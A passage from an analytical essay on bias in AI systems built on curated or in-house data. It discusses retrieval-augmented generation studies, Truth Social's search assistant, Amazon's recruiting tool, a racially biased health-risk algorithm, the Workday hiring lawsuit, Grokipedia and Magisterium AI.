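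| Model | No documents | Web, BM25 | Web, Contriever | Wikipedia, BM25 | Wikipedia, Contriever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.3 | 40.7 | 57.1 | 16.7 | 43.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 33.5 | 37.4 | 39.6 | 32.0 | 35.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.9 | 15.2 | 25.0 | 15.4 | 16.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.9 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 29.8 | 22.7 | 22.6 | 21.0 | 23.1 |
| GLM-4-Flash | 13.2 | 3.6 | 5.7 | 1.9 | 4.9 |
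| GLM-4-Plus | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The two Llama 3 models make the best comparison, since they come from the same family and agreed with the same share of stereotypes before retrieval. Retrieval greatly increased the smaller model's agreement and slightly reduced the larger one's. Zhang and colleagues suspect that small models rely too heavily on the passages or fail to recognize biased ones. Another possibility is that the smallest model began agreeing with statements regardless of their content. The test contained only stereotypes, so it can't distinguish this from a bias toward stereotypes.

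Zhang and colleagues conclude that the choice of search method and source matters little, which seems right for the large models but not for the small ones. For Llama 3.2 1B with Wikipedia, Contriever produced more than twice as much agreement as BM25. Replacing web pages with Wikipedia, a fairly typical form of curation, roughly halved the increase for Llama 3 8B with Contriever but made no difference with BM25.

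Model size can't fully explain why the two studies disagree, because both tested GPT-4o mini. Retrieved documents made it less likely to endorse a stereotype in Zhang and colleagues' test but more likely to make a stereotyped guess in Hu and colleagues' test. Rejecting an offensive statement is easier than responding that there isn't enough information to answer a question about two strangers, and retrieval seems to help with the first task but hurt performance on the second.

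### What the search adds

To find out where a bias comes from, a tester has to measure the collection, the search and the model separately. Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026) did this in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. Their political collection contained equal numbers of liberal and conservative statements, taken from the same set of paired statements that Fulay and colleagues had used. Their gender collection contained Wikipedia introductions to historical figures. The model had to choose between two answers that were equally acceptable, such as Plato or Susanne Langer as a philosopher whose work had impact. Converted from their scores to percentages, the results for the two models that never refused to answer are:

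| | Liberal | Male |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | 50% | 75% |
| Closest passage | 56% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no documents | 86% | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, one passage | 65% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, five passages | 63% | 83% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, no documents | 90% | 63% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, one passage | 66% | 90% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, five passages | 71% | 74% |

The balanced political collection removed a good deal of both models' liberal lean, measured against parity. This is good evidence for narrowing, and it required no retraining. The male-dominated collection increased bias instead. Llama had been nearly even-handed, but with this collection it chose a man more than four times out of five.

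The closest passage was about a man for 90% of the questions, although men made up 75% of the collection. The embedding model may favour men, or men's share of most occupations in the collection may be higher than 75% because women are concentrated in a few large ones. Zhao and colleagues didn't separate these explanations. They cite Kim and colleagues (2025), who retrained the embedding model to change the balance of the passages it fetched. With one passage per question, the bias of the answers changed linearly with the bias of the passages.

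Zhao and colleagues extended this relationship to several passages:

R = w₁E₁ + w₂E₂ + … + w_kE_k + b

Here R is the bias of the answers, E₁ is the average bias of the passages in first place, and w₁ is how strongly the model responds to that place. The constant b is mostly the model's own bias from training. The formula predicted political bias well for all four models in the study, but it predicted gender bias poorly for Google's Gemma 2 when there were five passages. On political questions, Llama and Gemma responded most to the first passages, so the order of the passages can affect the answers, as well as which way most of them lean.

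Results from the other two models support Hu and colleagues' point about confidence. Mistral refused every gender question when it had no documents but only 5% when it had five passages. Those refusals had made it look perfectly balanced, but with documents it chose men about three times as often as women.

### Remedies

Zhao and colleagues used their formula to choose passages that offset the expected bias. For each question, their method takes the 20 most relevant passages and labels each one +1 or −1 according to its group. It then scores each passage for each place in the prompt:

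score = relevance − μ × w × label

The number μ sets how strongly the method penalises bias. The method tries 81 values of μ and keeps the most relevant selection of passages whose predicted bias is close to zero. With two passages per question, the share of male answers from Llama fell from 90% to 49%, while the passages became moderately less relevant. The method barely changed Gemma's political answers, and it overshot with Qwen, whose share of liberal answers fell from 69% to 43%.

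The method needs a label for every passage, which is feasible for biographies but much harder for a company's e-mails. It also balances the passages only on average across all the questions, so a user who asks one question may still get five passages from the same side. Parity is a sensible target only because the questions had no right answer.

Another approach is to remove biased passages after the search. Zhang and colleagues had the answering model check each passage for bias, then restore any rejected passages that were essential to the question. Llama 3 8B's agreement with stereotypes fell from 25% to 4%, and it answered almost as many factual questions correctly as before. But agreement rose slightly for Mistral 7B and GPT-4o mini. Both models had agreed with about a third of the stereotypes to begin with, and a model that doesn't recognise a stereotype is unlikely to filter it out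 well.

Hu and colleagues had the most success reducing toxic output when they asked GPT-3.5 to summarise the retrieved passages before the main model read them. This worked better than changing the search. It is easy to try, but it adds another model whose training the organisation doesn't control.

All these experiments used models that are old by current standards. Even Zhao and colleagues' 2026 study used four small models from 2024, with 7 to 9 billion weights each. If the pattern in the Llama 3 pair continues, current large models should handle biased passages better, but that is a guess. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) provides some indirect evidence from an August 2026 experiment with the ratings company NewsGuard. Popular chatbots mostly disputed false stories spread by foreign states, while the AI summaries above search results did so less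 often. However, those systems search the open web, and resisting a false story is different from treating two groups alike.

### Truth Social's search assistant

In August 2025, Trump Media, which runs President Donald Trump's social network Truth Social, launched a search assistant built on the AI search engine Perplexity. In its launch statement (2025), the company promised to "exponentially increase the amount of information available to its users" and did not mention any limit on sources.

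On the day of the launch, Axios put the same seven questions to the assistant and to Perplexity's public website. Most were about politics, including the 2020 election and Trump's impeachments. *Truth Social's Perplexity search comes with Trump-friendly media sources* (2025) reports that Fox News was the most common source, or the only one, for all seven of the assistant's answers. The assistant's other sources were Fox Business, the *Washington Times* and the *Epoch Times*. The public website cited a wider range, including Wikipedia, Reddit, NPR and Politico, and had no source in common with the assistant. In most cases, the two still gave similar answers.

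Harwell (2025) found in the *Washington Post* report *New chatbot on Trump's Truth Social platform keeps contradicting him* that many of the chatbot's answers linked to conservative outlets but still disagreed with Trump. It said that the 2020 election wasn't stolen and that tariffs are a tax on Americans. When asked who the best president was, it pointed to polls in which Barack Obama had the highest favourability of any living president, citing a Fox News article.

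Perplexity told Axios that Truth Social was one of many customers building on its software and that any limit on sources would be Truth Social's doing. A Perplexity spokesman first told Harwell that Truth Social had used a feature for selecting sources, then said that it probably had, because Perplexity can't see how customers use its software. Trump Media didn't reply to Axios, and its response to the *Post* attacked the newspaper's reporters without addressing the sources. Given the citations, Truth Social very likely limited the sources, but neither company has confirmed it.

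Trump Media added a conversation history to the assistant in September 2025, according to its annual report. Two months later the news site The Bulwark asked it five questions, and The Independent's *Trump's own Truth Social AI tool is calling BS on his claims* reports that its answers still contradicted Trump's statements on tariffs, the 2020 election and the January 6 riot. The assistant was apparently still available in October 2026, when IBTimes UK covered a YouTuber's informal comparison of seven AI models that included it.

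This choice of sources is clearly biased if the standard is a range of political viewpoints, but on the evidence so far it produced little bias in the answers. This may be because the questions had factual answers that conservative outlets also report, or because the model could draw on its training. The tests can't separate the two explanations. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the passages changed the answers a great deal, but the questions had no right answer and the prompt told the model to choose based on the passages. Reporters would have learned more about Truth Social's assistant by asking which policies are wise or which news stories matter most. Separately from the answers, the links will mostly take readers who want to know more to Fox News.

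### Tracing an answer to its source

One argument for closed collections is that they make skewed answers easier to trace and correct, which these bias scores don't measure. An organisation can show outsiders a list of every document its assistant searches, but nobody can list the training text behind a particular sentence from a general model. If an answer looks skewed, a tester can read the passages that the system fetched, take one out and ask again. The search is the likely source of the skew if it fetched one-sided passages from a balanced collection, and the model is if the passages were balanced. The organisation can then correct a document the same day without retraining anything.

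For some purposes, a closed collection is the right standard. An assistant that explains a pension scheme should follow the scheme's rules, and other online material about pensions is mostly a distraction.

Truth Social's assistant shows both the value and the limits of traceable answers. Because the assistant cited its sources, Axios noticed within a day how narrow they were. But Trump Media didn't publish its list of allowed sources, and Perplexity didn't know what was on it, so reporters had to infer the list from a handful of answers.

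Citations can also be wrong. Columbia Journalism Review's *We compared eight AI search engines. They're all bad at citing news* found that AI search engines invented links and cited copies of articles instead of the originals, even when the AI company had a licensing deal with the publisher. These were older tools searching the open web. In a closed collection, software can easily check that a cited document exists and contains the quoted words. Checking that the passage supports the claim is harder, and citations don't show relevant passages that the search ranked too low to reach the model. An auditor therefore needs the passages ranked just below the cutoff as well as the ones the model received.

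## An organisation's own records as training data

Some organisations have enough records to train a system on those records alone. Many of these systems are simpler programs than language models and are used to score or rank people, and some of the best-known cases of bias involve them. Web text can't have caused the bias in these cases, so they are a useful test of whether narrowing the training data removes bias. A language model that a company fine-tunes on its own files can become biased in the same ways.

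### How records become labels

A developer needs labelled examples to train a scoring system. The labels are the recorded answers that the system learns to predict. An employer most wants to know who would do the job well, but its files mainly contain staff decisions and measurements made for other purposes, such as payroll or billing.

The easiest label to find is often a past decision, such as "hired" or "rejected". A system that predicts these decisions perfectly will repeat the unfair ones too. The nurses' ratings in the triage study were labels of this kind.

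A proxy label is a recorded quantity that stands in for what the developer wants to predict, such as medical costs for illness or arrests for crime. Random errors in a proxy largely average out over many examples, but they don't if the proxy consistently understates the real quantity for one group.

Some records do contain the outcome that matters, but only for people the organisation selected. A bank knows which borrowers repaid their loans, but not which rejected applicants would have. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two towns apply for a loan, and 800 in each town would repay. The loan officers know the first town well and approve 700 people there, of whom 665 (95%) repay. They know little about the second town, so they approve 300 people more or less at random, of whom 240 (80%) repay. A system trained on these records would rate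 people from the first town as safer borrowers, although applicants from both towns are equally likely to repay.

The error can also favour the group that the officers treated more strictly. If they had accepted people from the second town only if they had exceptional savings, those borrowers would have repaid unusually well, and a system without data on savings would overrate the town's other applicants. The bank can't tell from its repayment records alone which of these errors it has made. It would need outside evidence or have to lend to some people it normally rejects.

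### Amazon's recruiting tool

In 2014 Amazon began building programs to review job applicants' resumes. Dastin (2018) reported on the project for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, relying on five people familiar with it. The tool rated candidates from one to five stars. One source said Amazon wanted to feed in 100 resumes, get back the top five and hire those candidates.

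A team in Edinburgh trained the tool on resumes that Amazon had received over ten years, most of them from men. The team created 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and taught them to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' resumes.

By 2015 Amazon had realised that the tool was not rating candidates for software and other technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. It penalised resumes that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and downgraded graduates of two all-women's colleges. The models gave little weight to skills common among IT applicants, such as writing various kinds of code, and favoured verbs that appeared more often on male engineers' resumes, such as "executed" and "captured".

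Dastin doesn't specify what label the models learned to predict. If the label was who got hired, they may have copied recruiters' unfair decisions. If they only looked for resemblance to past applicants, they could have penalised the word "women's" even if every recruiter had been fair, because few past resumes contained it. In *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, an analysis for the American Civil Liberties Union, Goodman argues that a tool that looks for such resemblance is virtually guaranteed to reproduce the demographics of the existing workforce.

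Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral towards the terms it had identified. But the people who spoke to Dastin said the models might still sort candidates in other discriminatory ways.

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women with the same skills apply for jobs, and recruiters hire 20% of the men and 10% of the women. The word "executed" appears on 60% of the men's resumes and 30% of the women's, and has nothing to do with ability. Recruiters hired 150 of the 900 applicants who used the word (16.7%) and 150 of the 1,100 who didn't (13.6%). A model trained on these records without the applicants' sex will therefore treat "executed" as a sign of a good candidate. That word alone gives men an average advantage of about one percentage point in predicted hiring rate, but a model that uses 50,000 terms can combine many such clues and reproduce much more of the original 10-point gap.

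The team could have deleted "executed" too, but every deletion leaves other clues, and some deleted words would also have carried information about ability. Deleting words doesn't change the decisions the model is learning to predict.

Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017, partly because of the tool's bias and partly because it often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs. Its results were almost random, so the case is weak evidence about how a well-built system would behave. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. Dastin gives no figures for how much lower the tool rated women, so nobody can compare its bias with that of the recruiters.

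### Predicting cost instead of illness

Researchers had much better access to a health-care algorithm that hospitals and insurers across the United States used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined its inputs, its scores and the patients' later health. By industry estimates, health systems used such tools on about 200 million people a year.

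The team studied 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm gave each patient a risk score based on the previous year's insurance claims. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

A simple comparison of the scores would not have raised suspicion. The average score was at the 52nd percentile for Black patients and the 50th for white patients. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample and 17.7% of those selected for extra help. But they were also considerably sicker, as the yearly averages show:

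| | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Active chronic illnesses | 1.20 | 1.90 |
| Emergency visits | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| Hospitalisations | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Outpatient visits | 4.94 | 4.31 |
| Cost of care | $7,540 | $8,442 |

Obermeyer and colleagues therefore used a standard that takes illness into account. Patients with the same risk score should be equally sick on average, whatever their race:

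E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, white]

Here H is a measure of health, R is the risk score and E means the average. The algorithm failed this test. At the 97th percentile of risk score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8.

The algorithm was meant to identify people who needed care, but its label was the cost of their care. It predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients, as *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* points out. But because access to care was unequal, the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. Dividing average cost by the average number of chronic illnesses gives about $6,300 per illness for white patients and $4,400 for Black patients. This comparison is rough because some spending has nothing to do with chronic illness.

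Even patients who had the same amount spent on them could differ in how much care they needed. According to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, more of the spending on Black patients went on interventions such as emergency visits for complications of diabetes or high blood pressure. A patient who gets regular check-ups might cost as much as one who goes without them and ends up in an emergency department.

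The team simulated a fairer selection to estimate how many places Black patients had lost because of the bias. According to NIHCM's *Research Insights*, they replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. Black patients' share of those selected for extra help rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

### How an accurate prediction can be unfair

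Suppose a health system spends $100 on each unit of need for patients in group A, but only $70 for those in group B. It admits people to a programme if their predicted cost is at least $8,000. The need required for admission is then

need at the cut-off = $8,000 / spending per unit of need

which is 80 for group A and about 114 for group B. A patient with a need of 100 costs $10,000 in group A and gets in. An equally sick patient in group B costs $7,000 and doesn't. Both predictions are correct. The model doesn't have to know which group anyone belongs to, because last year's bills already reflect the difference in spending.

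Suppose each group has 1,000 people, whose needs are spread evenly between 0 and 150. The programme admits about 467 people from group A and 238 from group B. If it filled the same number of places by need, the cut-off would be about 97 for everyone, and it would admit about 352 people from each group.

Roughly 114 people in group A, with needs between 80 and 97, would lose their places to sicker people in group B. By the standard of equal treatment for equal need, this would remove the bias rather than relocate it, though the people who lost their places might well object.

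### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues tested this remedy by training new models on the hospital's data with different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions.

The researchers then worked with the algorithm's manufacturer, which confirmed the problem in its own data on about 3.7 million patients. Black patients in that data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same risk scores. With a new label that combined health and cost, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

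Changing the label therefore made a large difference without anyone discarding biased records or adding better ones. This is good evidence that a developer can remove much of a bias while still using an organisation's own data. But the comparison covers only Black and white patients, so the new label might have had different effects on groups the main analysis left out.

The number of diagnosed conditions is also a proxy. Doctors can diagnose only the patients they see, and Black patients had fewer outpatient visits, so the count may have missed some of their illnesses. The team also checked laboratory results and blood pressure readings, which depend less on doctors' judgement, and again found signs of worse health among Black patients than among white patients with the same risk scores.

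A hospital may be able to compare possible labels before building a full system. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method called AEquity, which its developers tested on three labels (total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions). AEquity identified the least biased label from a sample of 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data. Someone still has to propose a suitable label, and the data to calculate it must be available.

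### When more records make predictions worse

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) show in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that adding more data about each person to improve a poor prediction can make it worse when the label is a proxy.

Their main example is a model that uses arrests to estimate whether someone will commit another crime. Two people may have the same number of past arrests when only one of them lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If the neighbourhood has little effect on criminal behaviour, that person has probably committed fewer crimes than the other, because the police there catch a larger share of offenders. Adding the neighbourhood to the model makes it better at predicting arrests, but it also makes the model rate this person as more likely to offend, when they are probably less likely to.

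Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general result that simplifies to

change in error = V − 2C

The error here is the average squared difference between the prediction and the true outcome, such as actual offending. V is how much the predictions vary among people who are otherwise alike once the model uses the extra information. C is the covariance between those predictions and the true outcome among the same people, so it is positive if higher predictions go with higher true values.

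If the label is the true outcome, C equals V and the error changes by −V, so the extra information either reduces the error or leaves it unchanged. With a proxy label, C can be smaller than V. If C is zero or negative and the extra information changes the predictions at all, the error grows.

An organisation usually can't calculate C, because it uses a proxy when it has no record of the true outcome. Instead, it has to work out how its records were produced, for example by asking where the police patrol. Collecting more records won't show this by itself, and the usual accuracy test won't reveal the problem, because the model's predictions of the proxy will have improved.

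### Mobley v. Workday

A closely watched American lawsuit about AI in hiring concerns Workday, whose software employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using its hiring tools and was rejected each time. According to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), some rejections allegedly came within hours. The plaintiffs also argue that Mobley's degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college, could have indicated his race.

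The plaintiffs suing Workday allege that it trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces, which could reproduce past bias. *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, describes a more specific allegation about a tool called Workday Assessment Connector. If an employer disfavours candidates from a protected group, the tool allegedly detects this and recommends such candidates less often, which would mean it learns from the employer's past choices.

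Workday disputes these claims. It told Fortune (2025) that its AI compares the qualifications in an application with those the employer asked for, and that it doesn't train its tools to use or identify race, age or disability. At a court hearing, it described Assessment Connector as a bridge to other companies' AI features, but introduced no evidence for this.

Even a tool that ignores protected characteristics can use information that correlates with them. According to HR Dive (2026), the plaintiffs made this argument in an amended complaint in March 2026, alleging that Workday's tools used employment gaps and patterns of medical leave, which are common among people with conditions such as cancer.

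No court has found that Workday's tools are biased. The rulings so far decide which claims can proceed and who can join them. The court rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate, but it allowed claims of disparate impact, which concern seemingly neutral practices that disproportionately harm a protected group. To win their age claims, the plaintiffs must show a significant disparity and prove which practice caused it.

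In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin let Mobley notify other applicants aged 40 and over so that they could join the age claim. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the test for this as a "low bar". Lin relied mainly on the allegations and did not weigh the evidence on both sides. In March 2026 she ruled that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports that in June she allowed claims under California law because Workday has its headquarters there.

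In September 2026, the plaintiffs asked to turn the case into a class action covering race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November, Workday opposed this and asked Judge Lin to break up the existing age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored or screened the overwhelming majority of these people. Workday also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the available data contained no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation.

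These gaps are serious if Workday describes them accurately. Workday makes a weaker argument when it points out that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. People who join a lawsuit over rejected applications will mostly report rejections, whether or not the software contributed to them. A more informative test would compare the success rates of all older and younger applicants at both sets of employers. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

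### A hiring model compared with general models

There is also some evidence that a specialised hiring system can be fairer than a general language model. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025), Anzenberg and colleagues compared Match Score, a hiring model from the software company Eightfold AI, with general models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. They used about 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs and measured

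impact ratio = selection rate for a group / highest selection rate for any group

Match Score's lowest ratio for any racial group was 0.957, while the best general models scored 0.809 or lower. If each system selected 50% of the most successful group, Match Score would select about 48% of the least successful group, and the general models would select at most about 40%. Match Score was also more accurate, so it didn't achieve its more equal selection rates by choosing people at random.

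This result favours narrowing, but Anzenberg and colleagues were testing their own company's product. Match Score is also a different kind of model, so its training data may not explain the whole difference, and the general models are now old. Equal selection rates are only one standard, and they don't show whether a system rejected people who would have done the job well, because nobody knows how the rejected candidates would have performed.

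### Are a firm's own records the right standard?

A company might reply that its own records are the right standard for its work. It wants a system that reflects how it operates, and neither the web nor another company's files can provide that.

For some tasks, a model should predict what the organisation's records measure. An insurer setting next year's budget needs to predict cost, so the label in the health-care algorithm would have suited that task. An employer forecasting how many applications its recruiters will reject next month should train on past rejections, including the unfair ones.

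The reply fails when the company uses such a prediction to decide whom to hire or treat. The hospital's programme was meant for patients with complex health needs, so choosing them by predicted cost did not serve the programme's own purpose. Amazon wanted the best candidates, and whether a particular woman was one of them did not depend on past applicants being mostly men.

An employer has some right to decide what good work means. Its records may show that the people it hired performed well, but they can't show that the people it rejected would have performed worse. An employer that believes its past hires were the best people available could test that belief by interviewing some candidates whom the system ranks low, without telling the interviewers the rankings.

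The people these systems replace have biases too. A model trained on the decisions of many recruiters might even out some of their individual prejudices, and it is probably easier to change the label a model is trained to predict than the habits of a thousand recruiters. But a fault in a widely used system can affect the same applicant at many employers. The plaintiffs in *Mobley*, citing a Workday witness, say that more than 356 million applications were submitted through Workday Recruiting in 2024. That figure includes applications to employers that had not turned on the disputed features, so it doesn't show how many the AI scored.

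## Who chooses the texts, and by what right

Most organisations don't formally appoint a curator. A developer chooses the texts by setting a filter's cut-off, or a manager does by picking the folders an assistant will search. Ziems and colleagues observe that most users have little say in how language models are made, and that many people whose writing is in web corpora don't know it is there. A curator who offers a narrowed model as the less biased one is choosing a standard for all these people, so it is reasonable to ask what gives the curator that right.

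### Four grounds for authority

Expertise is one possible ground for choosing the texts. A cardiologist can recognise a guideline that later trials overturned, and a fluent Yoruba speaker can spot machine-translated nonsense that software labelled as Yoruba. A layperson would make more mistakes and might not notice them. But knowing a subject doesn't settle which standard a model should meet. Doctors know more about diabetes than most of their patients, but this gives them no special right to decide how a model describes patients who miss appointments, and the notes in which researchers found stigmatising language were written by trained clinicians.

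Ownership is a different kind of claim. A company that pays for a system and is legally responsible for it has good reason to decide what the system is for. Newspapers aren't expected to print every view, and readers are probably better off with several owners of different outlooks than with one approved selection. A company's claim to choose the texts is weaker, because it can own a model without owning the texts used to train it. Ownership also gives other people no reason to think the selection is good.

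Consent may be the most attractive basis for the right to choose the texts, since it doesn't require people to agree on a standard. If adults choose a system knowing how its maker picked the sources, others have little cause to object. This fails if users don't know the criteria or can't refuse, as when their employer provides only one assistant. Users also can't consent for other people the system affects. Ziems and colleagues give the example of a model that helps doctors write clinical notes, which affects patients who never use it.

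Finally, the people whom the texts describe might have a say. They are harmed when a model misdescribes them, and they often know things that outsiders' texts leave out. But they also have a reason to favour texts that flatter them. McGrady (2025) remarks in *With Grokipedia, Top-Down Control of Knowledge Is New Again* that plenty of companies, influencers and politicians would like an encyclopaedia to describe them in their own words. The argument for giving people a say is much stronger for a minority that outsiders have written about for centuries than for a senator or an oil company, though someone still has to decide who speaks for the minority.

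These grounds support different decisions. Experts are best placed to judge whether a text is accurate, owners to say what a system is for, users to decide whether to accept it, and the people the texts describe to control material that came from them. A curator can have a good claim to one of these decisions and little claim to the others.

### An owner's corpus: Grok and Grokipedia

On 20 June 2025 Elon Musk announced that Grok, the language model made by his company xAI, would rewrite the entire body of human knowledge, as Ngo (2025) reported in *Elon Musk says he is using his AI tool Grok*. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge*, Grok would add missing information, delete errors, and then be retrained on the result. Musk said models trained on uncorrected data contain "far too much garbage".

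This goes further than selecting texts, because the curator would replace them. It is also somewhat circular, since a model that learned from the garbage would decide what to correct. A capable model can find factual errors and contradictions, but when sources disagree about what matters or how to describe it, someone has to decide, and under this plan that person is ultimately xAI's owner. The Decoder also reports that in February 2025 an xAI employee changed Grok's instructions so that it would ignore sources describing Musk or Donald Trump as spreaders of misinformation. xAI confirmed the change and called it unauthorised, but one employee had still been able to change which sources Grok would ignore.

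Grokipedia, an encyclopaedia written by Grok, is the closest thing to this plan that outsiders can examine. It launched on 27 October 2025 with about 885,000 articles. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, collected almost all of them within days and found that 56% carried a notice that the content was adapted from Wikipedia. Wikipedia's licence gave xAI the right to do this, but volunteers wrote much of the text that xAI controlled.

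Musk's complaint about Wikipedia has a serious version. McGrady explains that under Wikipedia's neutrality policy, editors are meant to summarise the best available sources in proportion, judging quality by criteria such as fact-checking and editorial oversight. Anyone who thinks universities and the press lean left will expect an encyclopaedia that summarises them to lean left too. This is a dispute about expertise, and Wikipedia's editors can't resolve it by following their policy more carefully.

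Grokipedia's mix of sources differs from Wikipedia's. Triedman and Mantzarlis checked both encyclopedias' citations against Wikipedia editors' reliability ratings of 880 websites. Sites rated "generally reliable" supplied 12.7% of Wikipedia's citations and 7.7% of Grokipedia's, while sites rated "generally unreliable" supplied 2.9% and 5.4%, respectively. Grokipedia also cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times, a tiny fraction of its citations, while Wikipedia did not cite it.

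The list is Wikipedia's own, so this comparison measures Grokipedia by its rival's standard. The paper discloses that Triedman works part-time as a contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise. A second comparison used reliability scores that combine several outside ratings. Sites scoring at least 0.6 out of 1 supplied 27.4% of Wikipedia's citations and 21.3% of Grokipedia's. Grokipedia's share was about a fifth lower by this measure, compared with about two fifths lower by Wikipedia's list. Academic sites made up 19 of Grokipedia's 100 most-cited sites and two of Wikipedia's, a difference that doesn't count against Grokipedia.

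*Selective divergence between Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles* (Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compared 17,790 pairs of articles on the topics that Wikipedia's editors revise most. About a third of the pairs were nearly the same. In the rest, the news outlets that Grokipedia cited were further right on average than those Wikipedia cited, though Grokipedia's most-cited outlets still leaned left.

### Correction or a new slant?

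A shift to the right doesn't by itself show that Grokipedia is more biased, because Wikipedia may have been too far left to begin with. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) tried to judge each encyclopaedia separately. Four language models, including Grok, rated articles on 1,394 members of governments around the world, on a scale from strongly biased against the person to strongly biased in favour. On average, the models rated 39% of Grokipedia's articles and 29.7% of Wikipedia's as biased for or against the person. Even Grok's ratings showed slightly more bias in Grokipedia.

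The ratings partly support Musk's complaint. Wikipedia was somewhat more favorable to politicians from parties that support LGBT equality, by 0.08 points on the five-point scale for each standard deviation of support. In Grokipedia this effect reversed to −0.10. Grokipedia was also more favorable to politicians of the economic right, by 0.22 points per standard deviation, a tilt that was not significant in Wikipedia. This looks like relocation, since one modest bias changed direction and a larger one appeared on another topic.

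Vlahos and colleagues based their definition of neutrality on Wikipedia's, because Grokipedia doesn't offer one. When they removed the definition from the instructions for a sample of 100 pairs, 86% of the ratings stayed the same, so the wording probably didn't determine the result. The bigger weakness is that no people checked the ratings, and the judges differed widely in strictness. DeepSeek rated 87% of the articles neutral and Claude only 25%.

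Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, found a different pattern in biographies of American politicians. They used a classifier to estimate, for each sentence, the probability that its author supports conservatives and the probability that its author supports liberals, and defined an article's lean as the first minus the second. In February 2026, Grokipedia's version was further right than Wikipedia's for 89% of 572 Republicans, but for only 53% of 590 Democrats.

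For 1,022 politicians they also had a score based on votes in Congress, which runs from about −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). In November, the difference between the two encyclopaedias followed a straight line:

Grokipedia's lean − Wikipedia's lean = 0.067 + 0.227 × voting score

A politician who scores 0.5 therefore moves right by about 0.18, and one who scores −0.5 moves left by about 0.05. The gap between liberals and conservatives roughly doubled, whereas correcting a uniform left-wing slant would have moved everyone right by the same amount. Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia spreads politicians further apart rather than favouring a party, and suggest that Grok may write about each politician as that politician's supporters would.

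That conclusion is a little generous, because the line also includes a constant rightward shift of 0.067. This shift puts the balance point at a voting score of about −0.3, so some moderate Democrats move right too. The classifier also can't distinguish taking a side from describing one. Grokipedia calls Ohio's governor Mike DeWine "a longstanding pro-life advocate" in a sentence about an abortion law he signed. The classifier rated the author as almost certainly conservative, though a liberal could write the same words. One could even argue that Wikipedia's drier style hides how far apart American politicians are.

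The most obvious fear about an owner is favouritism, but the evidence on this is reassuring. Koch and Posztos compared 27 Republicans in races where Musk's political committee had spent at least $100,000 with 31 in similarly contested races where it hadn't. The shifts were 0.172 and 0.156 respectively, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The groups are small, but a large advantage for Musk's candidates would probably have shown up.

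### A doctrine as the standard: Magisterium AI

The American company Longbeard launched Magisterium AI, a chatbot for questions about Catholicism, in July 2023. *Magisterium* is the Church's word for its teaching authority and for the teaching itself. *Magisterium AI in Theological Inquiry and Religious Education* (2025) describes the chatbot as combining several AI technologies with a large database of Catholic texts to produce faithful answers. According to the chatbot's listing in Apple's app store, it draws on more than 28,000 Church documents and cites them in its answers.

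Here the curator states a standard, fidelity to Catholic teaching, and doesn't pretend that it is neutral between religions. Suppose a user asks whether a divorced person may remarry in church. A faithful answer is that the Church doesn't allow it while the first spouse is alive, unless a Church tribunal has found that the first marriage was never valid. A Catholic who wants to know what the Church teaches will find no bias in this answer, but a user who wants to know what Christians believe may call it one-sided, because Orthodox and most Protestant churches allow remarriage in some circumstances.

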